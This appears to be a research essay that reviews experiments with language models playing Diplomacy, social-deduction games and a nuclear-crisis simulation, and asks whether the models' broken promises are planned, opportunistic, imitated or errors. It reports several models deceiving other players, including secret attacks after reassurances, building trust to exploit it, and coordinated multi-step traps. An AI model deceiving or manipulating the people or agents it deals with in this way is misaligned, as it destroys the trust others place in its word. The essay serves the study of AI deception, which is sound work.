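Here p₁ is the first player's average number of welfare points per year, and so on. The formula multiplies the players' results, so the score is zero if any player has no points. The players do best if they split the centres peacefully in the first year and disband all their units that winter. Six powers then have five centres each and Italy has four, for a score of about 4.8.

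GPT-4 had the highest score and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a program that chose its orders at random, but many of the other models did no better than the random program or did worse. This is partly because the random program sometimes disbands units and rarely organises a successful attack, but it also means that most of these models failed to benefit from peace. Llama 2, for example, captured no extra centres and then seemed to alternate between disbanding units and building them again.

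In all five games, GPT-4's players took neutral centres, soon began disbanding units, and never rearmed. They hardly ever tried to enter an occupied province, and in their private reasoning they did not consider attacking anyone. They also barely bargained. When Austria and Turkey both planned to move to Bulgaria, Turkey said so and Austria gave way.

Under welfare rules, talking helped: the players' joint score was much lower without messages and tended to rise with the number of message rounds. In the standard game, by contrast, o1 lost about half its centres when the other players could talk. An agreement between two players in the standard game usually comes at a third player's expense, while players under welfare rules can agree on something that benefits all of them.

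### Captured centres

Mukobi and colleagues compared the two versions of the game by counting how often one player captured another's centre. This happened much more often under standard rules, in games of various lengths. The count leaves out neutral centres, so it measures fighting and not just expansion. It would also include centres given away in a trade, but the models did not seem to make such trades.

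GPT-4's messages changed as well. In the standard game, it planned attacks with one player against another and often moved into occupied provinces. It also tended to announce attacks in advance and call them defensive. Germany, for example, told France that it would take Brest "to ensure security" because the French fleet there was a threat, though France starts the game with a fleet in Brest.

At least one message was more seriously deceptive. Russia asked Austria to keep Galicia free of armies. Austria replied that its army was leaving for Ukraine and that Galicia would be a demilitarised zone, but in the same turn it also ordered its army in Vienna into Galicia.

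GPT-4 was more aggressive under the standard rules than under welfare rules, but the standard games that Mukobi and colleagues examined still had very little conflict compared with games between people.

### One hostile player

The peace between GPT-4's players depended on no player trying to exploit it. Mukobi and colleagues gave one country to an "exploiter", which GPT-4 controlled at first. Once the other players had ten units or fewer between them, or three years had passed, a program trained on no-press Diplomacy took over and attacked. When the exploiter had more than ten centres, or two years remained, GPT-4 resumed control and disarmed to collect the points.

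A single exploiter profited at everyone else's expense. In another set of games, two countries that did not border each other were exploiters. Together they conquered more of the map than a lone exploiter did, but each gained less because they had to share it.

These gains are rough estimates. Mukobi and colleagues ran one game for each of five countries and reported the largest gain, so a single lucky game could determine the result. For pairs, they took the smaller of the two partners' gains, then reported the largest of these across five pairs. The results clearly show that cheating can help, but they overstate how much it helps on average.

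The victims' reasoning is quite painful to read. In one game, Germany captured an English home centre. England, which had no units left, wrote that it was "heartening" to see powers like Germany upholding their non-aggression pacts. Austria wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying and then disbanded its only unit. In a game with two exploiters, Turkey congratulated itself on having maximised its welfare points by disbanding after Russia took every Turkish centre, although a player with no centres earns no more points.

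GPT-4 disarmed, as the plan in the proof required, but it did not organise the punishment that the plan also required, even when an attack was obvious and the other players still had time to build units.

GPT-4 may also have stayed peaceful partly because it wasn't very good at fighting. Mukobi and colleagues first tried to create exploiters by telling language models to exploit the other players, which worked much less well than using the trained program. All six models are old now, and a current model might be better at defending itself and at noticing that its neighbours are defenceless.

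### Rules or instructions?

The welfare games and the standard games used different prompts. The welfare prompt explained the points, told the model to maximise its own total, and added that a player with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some of its units. The standard prompt left out this passage. It told the model that it was an expert playing Diplomacy but never stated a goal.

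The drop in captured centres could therefore come from the rules, the stated goal or the advice to disband. The advice also warned that players would need some military power to enforce agreements and defend themselves. GPT-4 followed the advice to disarm and mostly ignored the warning. Perhaps a model trained to be agreeable is more likely to act on a suggestion to make peace.

It would take four sets of games to separate the rules from the advice:

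| | Without advice to disband | With advice to disband |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | Many captured centres | Not tested |
| Welfare rules | Tested mainly with Claude Instant 1.2 | Few captured centres |

The lower-left test was one of eleven changes that Mukobi and colleagues made to the welfare prompt. In another, they renamed the points "Oppression Points" and said they represented how much a power had invested in controlling its citizens. This was a clever way to check whether models disarmed for the points or because "welfare" sounded good. Unfortunately, the model they tested most fully, Claude Instant 1.2, had the lowest score to begin with. Some changes improved its score, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused it less, but none raised it to the level of random play. The researchers tried only some of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and these made no difference or lowered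 the score.

The rules probably account for a good part of the effect, because they let a player earn more by disarming, and a competent model should respond to that incentive without a hint. But the experiment can't establish how much of the effect they explain. Running GPT-4 in all four conditions would have been the obvious next step, but an expensive one in 2023, when most games used more than three million tokens.

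### Telling models to attack

Duffy and colleagues had the opposite problem in 2025. Their models were too passive, so they wrote three new versions of the prompt to make them attack more:

| Prompt | What it told the model | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Expand aggressively and avoid passive holds | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
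| Version 2 | Nearly every hold is a wasted turn, and even failed moves force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Players who hold never win, and you must name at least one centre you will capture | 24.1% |

With version 3 of the prompt, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. This version also described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Every reported that the other models reacted similarly.

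The more aggressive play was also more successful. Version 3 of the prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10, and the model captured nearly twice as many centres as it did with the baseline prompt.

Version 3 changed several things at once, as the welfare experiment did, so the aggressive wording may not explain the whole effect. The prompt included more examples of support orders and made the model name its targets, which forces it to plan. Mistral-Small's support orders also succeeded more often with this prompt, which a warlike tone alone doesn't easily explain. A version with the same examples and planning step but without the conquistador language would show how much the tone mattered.

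Duffy and colleagues don't report how often models broke promises under each version of the prompt, which would also be useful to know. A model that follows Version 1's instruction to put its allies' moves second may agree to support an ally and then use the unit for its own attack. A judge would count that as a broken promise, although the model was doing what its prompt required. Running their two judges on games with different prompts could provide the missing figures.

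### How spontaneous was the aggression?

Even the baseline prompts, which Duffy and colleagues used for their benchmark, encourage expansion. The standing instructions begin with the goal, "Achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centers", and then tell the model to "expand aggressively". The instructions for writing orders add that holds tend to be wasted.

A player needs eighteen centres to win, so any fair explanation of the game would mention that number. The rest is advice on how to play, and all of it favours attacking. If the public games of June 2025 used the same wording, R1 already had instructions to conquer Europe when it made the threat that Every called "unprompted". Duffy and colleagues are more careful in their 2026 version, whose ethics statement says the framework "intentionally elicits" betrayal and other strategic behaviours.

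This weakens any claim that chat models are aggressive by nature, but it doesn't explain everything they did. The baseline instructions tell a model to expand but don't tell it to lie. A model could try to expand aggressively while keeping its word, as some human players do. Showing that the instructions encouraged a model to attack therefore doesn't show whether a model that broke its word had planned to.

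GPT-4's standard games from 2023 are better evidence of unprompted aggression than anything from 2025, because their prompt set no goal and did not recommend attacking. GPT-4 still invaded its neighbours and misled Russia about Galicia, presumably because it knew from its training what a Diplomacy player is supposed to do. But it fought much less than people do, which suggests that its unprompted aggression was fairly mild.

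Mistral-Small's baseline results support the same conclusion, since it mostly ordered its units to hold despite its instructions. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models' training data includes too little Diplomacy strategy. Not every hold is a sign of caution, but the need for three prompt rewrites suggests that the model was not inclined to attack.

The best argument that the models' personalities mattered is that they behaved differently under identical instructions. Claude Opus 4 did not turn against the other powers as it grew, although every other model did. The shared prompt can explain how much the models attacked overall, but not why some attacked more than others.

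However, the differences between models may depend on the prompt. In a comparison by Every, several models played France over 20 games, with basic and aggressive instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best player with the basic prompt. GPT-5 did poorly with it, but the aggressive prompt turned it "from a patsy into a formidable contender". GPT-5 mainly needed clearer encouragement, though the basic-prompt games alone might have made it look timid or weak.

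*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* cites other work in which changing the prompt was enough to turn a model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one, so a label such as "pacifist" or "schemer" should come with the prompt that produced it. The fairest test would give every model at least three prompts: one that states only the rules, one that recommends attacking, and one that recommends keeping agreements. If the models ranked the same in aggression under all three, the difference in style between them would be real. A hobbyist could run a first version of this test by replaying single phases with small models.

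## Is the betrayal planned, or copied from what people write about the game?

An instruction to expand aggressively can explain why a model invades its neighbour, but not why it first promises not to. In the public games of June 2025, o3 deceived Germany deliberately and for a long time. Most other broken promises are harder to explain because the published records rarely show when, or whether, the model decided to break them.

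Suppose France promises Germany in spring that it will leave Munich alone for the rest of the year, and attacks Munich in autumn. There are four likely explanations:

- France planned the attack before it made the promise, perhaps so that Germany would send its army elsewhere. The promise was a lie.
- France meant what it said, then noticed in autumn that Munich was empty and changed its mind. This is opportunism.
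- People who write about Diplomacy love the "stab", a sudden attack on an ally, and the model reproduced the pattern. This is imitation.
- France forgot the promise or wrote the wrong order. This is error.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | France's private notes before the promise | If Germany leaves no opening | What should reduce the betrayals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Mention an attack | France tries to create one | Making the attack unprofitable from the start |
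| Opportunism | No mention of an attack | France keeps its word | Keeping Munich defended |
| Imitation | Could go either way | France may attack anyway, even at a loss | Hiding that the game is Diplomacy |
| Error | No mention of an attack | France breaks its word about as often | Better notes and simpler orders |

A betrayal can be both planned and imitated. A chess player who learned a trap from a book still has to notice when the position allows it, and human Diplomacy players also learn about betrayal from articles and from people who have betrayed them. Cicero separated the two, since its planning engine chose the attacks and its excuses afterwards probably came from human games. In a chat model, the same network chooses the attacks and writes the excuses, so the design doesn't help to separate planning from imitation.

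Chat models have almost certainly learned about stabs from text, although a capable model might also work out the idea from the rules. The more useful question is whether they betray allies selectively, when it improves their position, or because that is what happens in stories about Diplomacy.

### Dating a decision from the diary

A model in Duffy and colleagues' harness records its intentions only after the negotiations, too late to show what it meant when it made a promise. But alliances usually last for several seasons, and the notes from one season come before the messages of the next. Researchers could therefore compare France's notes from spring with the promise it makes to Germany in autumn:

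| Notes in spring | Message in autumn | Notes in autumn | Orders | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Munich next season | Promises peace | Take Munich | Attacks | Planning |
| Keep the pact | Promises peace | Munich is empty, take it | Attacks | Opportunism |
| Keep the pact | Promises peace | Keep the pact | Attacks | Error, or a very late change of mind |

Imitation has no row of its own because a copied betrayal could leave any of these records.

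o3 is still the best candidate for planned betrayal. It reassured Germany for more than 40 game years while telling others a different story, which forgetfulness or a single change of mind hardly explains. If o3 wrote in its notes in an early season that it was misleading Germany, the reassurances that followed were lies from the start. If o3 could have taken German centres sooner in the game where, according to Every, it secretly protected Germany, waiting would favour planning over opportunism, because an opportunist would have taken them as soon as it could.

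Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy is much weaker evidence. The diary extract rules out a slip in the notation, but Kimi-K2 could have planned the invasion in 1906, thought of it in 1908 or lost track of the deal in between.

Duffy and colleagues don't settle the question either. In one picture caption, they call the invasion "planned" but also give it as an example of "opportunistic" betrayal. Their instructions for the model judge define a betrayal as opportunistic if it seizes an unexpected advantage and strategic if it is part of a long-term plan. Kimi-K2's notes from autumn 1906 and the two seasons of 1907 would probably show which label is right. If they show that it was already targeting Rome when it offered to move an army next door to Tuscany, the offer was part of the attack.

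If the harness's question about intentions does suggest a betrayal, the effect could be quite strong, because the model turns a vague inclination to attack into a written plan, and the harness then includes that plan in the next request as the model's own intention. The notes therefore help cause the orders, which makes them better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. For the same reason, models in this harness may plan more betrayals than they would if nobody asked about their intentions.

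Messages to other players can also show when a player decided to betray another, without relying on the diary. If France tells Italy that it will attack Munich and then promises Germany peace, it can't keep both promises. France might be lying to Italy rather than Germany, but its orders will usually show which promise it meant. Researchers could search existing games for such contradictory messages, including games between people, who don't leave diaries.

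### Can a model play Diplomacy from memory?

Duffy and colleagues list "Resistant to Memorization" among Diplomacy's advantages as a test, arguing that the game is too open-ended for a model to solve by recognising patterns or recalling its training data. They kept this claim in the version published in 2026, where they also argue that the timing of the models' betrayals demonstrates "strategic reasoning beyond pattern matching".

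A model can't look up what to do in a given position, because after a turn or two a game will rarely match anything the model has read. The board starts with 22 units. If each had only five sensible orders, there would be 5²², or about 2.4 quadrillion, ways to play the first turn, even before counting the messages.

Every standard game starts from the same position, and players have spent decades writing about what to do next. Many openings and alliances have names. The Lepanto is an Italian plan to attack Turkey with Austria's agreement, and the Juggernaut is an alliance between Russia and Turkey. A model trained on this writing may have learned which neighbours tend to cooperate, which provinces they agree to leave empty and when they usually fall out, even if the exact position was not in its training data. The stab, a surprise attack on an ally, is even easier to copy because it applies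 almost anywhere on the board.

The claim about memorisation is reasonable if it means that a model can't win by repeating moves from old games, but it doesn't show that the models worked out betrayal for themselves. Well-timed betrayals are also weak evidence of that, because advice about betrayal is mostly about when to do it.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with Duffy and colleagues' suggestion that models hold too often because their training data lacks Diplomacy strategy, which implies that their play does depend on that data. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the data may include a lot about the game's reputation and little about how to coordinate six units. A model trained on it might write messages like an experienced player's while still making a beginner's moves.

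The models' messages show clearer evidence of imitation. When o3 demanded that Kimi-K2 give up its last fleet, it addressed Kimi-K2 as "Sultan" and signed the message as Tsar Nicholas, and Kimi-K2 replied in the same style. Both models were playing historical characters as well as the game, as R1 did in Every's public games.

A model can copy a style of writing and still choose its moves carefully, so the style doesn't prove that the betrayals are copied too. If they are copied, how often a model keeps its promises should depend on which historical character it plays, even when the position is the same. Researchers could test this by replaying one position with the powers' names swapped and checking whether "Russia" breaks more promises than "France".

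### Changing the rules or the names

Welfare Diplomacy partly tests whether GPT-4 copies what people write about the game, because GPT-4 could not have read strategy advice for a variant that its inventors were still testing. If GPT-4 copied the usual betrayals whenever it recognised a Diplomacy board, it would not have disarmed, although the prompt's advice to disband units may partly explain why it did.

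Claude Opus 4 treated a draw as possible when the rules did not allow one. This may be an example of the opposite, in which a model follows something it learned in training instead of the rules it was given.

The best test would keep the rules and change the names. The map could become an invented archipelago with the same connections between places, and the prompt would never mention Diplomacy, the great powers or the year 1901. The best orders would be the same apart from their labels. If models still broke their promises as often, the game's reputation would not be necessary for the betrayal. A large drop would suggest that the reputation matters.

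Such a drop could also occur because models play worse without familiar names. A model that can no longer use memorised information about which provinces are neighbours will make more mistakes and miss more chances to attack. It would help to examine deliberate attacks on allies separately, and to give the model enough practice or explanation to restore its ordinary play to its previous level.

The names probably have some effect. Duffy and colleagues cite Lorè and Heydari (2024), who found that both a game's structure and the story around it influenced the choices of GPT-4 and Llama 2. This fits the idea that models use what they have learned with some judgement, but it doesn't show how much of a betrayal in Diplomacy comes from learning and how much from judgement.

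### Writing down the plan before the promise

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues solved the timing problem by asking for the plan first. Five copies of the same model played one of six simple games for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each combination of model and game. Each round had three steps:

1. Every player privately wrote down what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it might react to the others.
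2. The players made their announcements one after another, and each could read the earlier ones.
3. Every player read all the announcements and privately chose its real action.

If a player broke its announcement, the researchers checked whether the announcement had already contradicted the private plan:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

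The rate was above 90% in the conditions with the most deception. Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and game, their figures work out to about 79%, so roughly one in five broken announcements was not planned in this sense. The rate also varied a great deal between games:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |
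| Paying tokens into a shared pool | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 54% | 89% | 28% |
| Going to a bar that may be too crowded | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| Volunteering to bear a cost | 4.5% | 44% | 87% |
| Working on a project limited by its laziest member | 76% | No broken announcements | 75% |

In the restaurant and token games, the most profitable action is the same whatever the other players do, so a player can choose it before hearing any announcements. Ordering the expensive meal, for example, is always the most profitable choice because the others cover most of the extra cost. In the other four games, the best action depends on what everyone else is about to do, so it makes sense to decide late. About 97% of the broken announcements were premeditated in the restaurant and token games, compared with 67% in the other four. For GPT-5.2 and Claude alone, the figure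 for those four games was 54%.

Diplomacy is much more like the other four games. Whether France should attack Munich depends on where Germany's army is going and whether Italy will help, and France learns more about both during the negotiations. I therefore expect a good deal of opportunism in Diplomacy, even from models that plan their lies in the restaurant game, and I wouldn't apply the "over 90%" figure to it.

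### Were the plans really plans to deceive?

Some of the plans may not have been deceptive. Shi and colleagues compare the action a player planned with the action it announced, but the player could read other announcements in between. A player might plan to stay away from the bar, learn that the others are staying away too, and sincerely announce that it will go. In 18.4% of its turns in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 announced something other than its plan and then did what it had announced. The researchers label this "intended deceptive", although an honest change of mind before the announcement would look the same. They also asked the models what they planned to announce, so comparing the planned action with the planned announcement would measure deceit better.

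The paper's definition of premeditation is also slightly inconsistent. The text excludes betrayals where the final action differs from both the plan and the announcement, but the formula includes them. This matters only in games with more than two options. The average rate in the three two-option games is still about 80%, so the inconsistency probably doesn't affect the main result much.

The prompts may also have raised the rate. They had separate questions for what the player would do and what it would say, which suggests that the answers might differ. They also repeated the player's plan before the announcement and before the final choice. Including "I'll announce cheap but choose expensive" in the prompt, labelled as the player's private plan, could make a model more likely to follow it, just as including a model's summary could in the Diplomacy harness.

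In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement it made in the first round and 6% of those it made in the second. Claude's players kept ordering the expensive meal almost every time, but they mostly stopped claiming that they would order the cheap one. The first-round lies can't have come from experience in the game, because Claude had not yet seen anybody play. They may have come from the payoffs or from textbook accounts of people cheating in such games. If Claude was copying such accounts, it was able to largely stop after one round.

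### Signals and accidents in a nuclear crisis

A game with no strategy guide is a better test of whether models would deceive without the influence of Diplomacy's reputation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

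A model chose its signal and its action in the same step, so it had no time to forget the signal or receive a better offer. A clear mismatch was therefore usually a lie in the strict sense. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signalled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Small mismatches could still be errors of judgement, because the models saw descriptions of the options without numbers to rank them. But in one game, Claude signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, a gap too large to be a misreading.

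Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the conflict turned nuclear, most of them were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust in order to exploit it. There is good evidence that it exploited trust. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, quotes Claude's private reasoning that its rival expected "continued restraint based on my previous responses" and that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake.

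However, Claude wrote this when it was about to escalate, so it doesn't show that the earlier honesty was part of a plan. Claude risked little by signalling honestly while the stakes were low, so it may have been honest for ordinary reasons and found the resulting trust useful later. To show a plan, the early reasoning would have to mention a future betrayal. The same applies to a Diplomacy ally who behaves well for five years and then attacks.

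GPT-5.2's most dramatic strike was partly an accident. In the next-to-last turn, it signalled a serious escalation and did much less. In its final turn, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose one. The simulation occasionally replaces an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and here it replaced the campaign with all-out nuclear war. The game's record therefore makes it look as if GPT-5.2 established a habit of bluffing and then did far more than it had announced.

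Payne explains this in the main text, although a footnote still says that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The rival saw only the result, so it couldn't tell whether GPT-5.2 had chosen it. The Diplomacy harness can similarly change a model's move by replacing an unusable order with a hold. A researcher who compares promises only with the final orders could easily mistake this technical failure for a planned betrayal.

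GPT-5.2 also changed its behaviour when a game had a deadline. It won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a time limit. This suggests it was responding to the situation and not just repeating one style of play, though Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain some of the change. The Diplomacy prompts also state the year in which the game ends. If models time their betrayals deliberately, they should break more promises near that date, when a betrayed ally has little time to retaliate.

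Payne's results make it unlikely that models deceive in Diplomacy only because of what people write about betrayal in the game. But they don't rule out imitation of other writing, because people have also written a great deal about nuclear strategy. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", which closely resembles Richard Nixon's "madman theory" of frightening opponents by seeming irrational. The simulation also gave one of the two countries a risk-taking leader, so Gemini may sometimes have been playing the character it was given, though it could still have used that character for a purpose.

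### Conspiracies that other players carry out

In Patel's 2026 games of Blood on the Clocktower, evil players had to share their plans with their teammates, so some plans survive as messages. Before GPT-6 Astra's evil leader lied by publicly accusing a teammate, that teammate had privately suggested the accusation and written, "I'm expendable". The message is stronger evidence of planning than a diary entry because it affected what another player did.

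Claude Opus 5.5's plan to inherit the leadership had a second stage. The good team included the Saint, whose execution would give the evil team an immediate win. While calling for the evil leader's execution, Claude proposed that the village execute the player who claimed to be the Saint if the game continued afterwards. Killing the leader would normally end the game, so if it continued, that would seem to prove the Saint had lied. The Saint accepted the deal. Claude knew the game would continue because it was about to become the leader itself.

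The trap is hard to explain as a recited story, because it depended on that game's particular roles and on what the Saint had already said. The idea behind it was not necessarily original, since players of Mafia and Werewolf, which have similar secret teams, have long sacrificed teammates to gain trust, a tactic they call "bussing". The models seem to have adapted a familiar trick to the situation, which is probably the best example here of planning combined with imitation.

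The games are weaker evidence of what a model would do in Diplomacy, where a player can choose to be a reliable ally. They show that current models can plan and coordinate a deception over several steps, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are much more capable than the models in the 2025 Diplomacy games, so o3 or Kimi-K2 may not have been able to do the same.

### Do the written reasons explain the actions?

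Most of this evidence depends on models' own accounts of what they were doing. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation because a private plan is also text that the model generates and may not reflect the process behind its choice.

Their two studies used the same six games but give quite different impressions. In *When Agents Lie*, most broken announcements followed a written plan. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for awareness of deception, on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic awareness). For most models, most of the ratings were low.

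The two studies used different models, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* assigned the promises. They also made different requests. One asked for a strategy in advance, while the other asked for an action and "brief reasoning". A model that has two sentences to justify an expensive meal may well leave out the promise. So if a model doesn't write down an intention, that is poor evidence that it had none, and if it does, it may partly be responding to how the question was asked.

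On the rating scale, a model could get the top score for applying game theory or noting that others might also deviate, even if it never acknowledged breaking a promise. The lowest scores are easier to interpret than the highest, but they still cover only what the model wrote.

Models don't always follow their own reasoning, even when it is accurate. In Payne's simulation, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. Gemini realised that GPT-5.2's false alarms might conceal a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

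A model's written reasons may also leave out some causes. In Duffy and colleagues' prompt tests, old orders influenced new ones, but a model is unlikely to say that it attacked because it wrote something similar last season. It will probably give a military reason, which may be sensible but not the whole cause. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues also cite Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), who show that a model's internal states can differ from what it writes.

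The Diplomacy harness makes it fairly easy to test whether a diary note affected a model's orders. Researchers could return to the turn in which Kimi-K2 invaded Italy and have it choose its orders 100 times with the note about Rome in its diary and 100 times without it. If it invaded much less often without the note, the note helped to cause the invasion, but if it invaded just as often, the note only described something it would have done anyway.

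Researchers could also add a reminder of the 1906 agreement. If Kimi-K2 then stayed out of Rome, it had probably forgotten the deal. If it invaded anyway, forgetting would be a poor explanation, but researchers would still need the notes from 1906 to tell whether the betrayal was planned or opportunistic.
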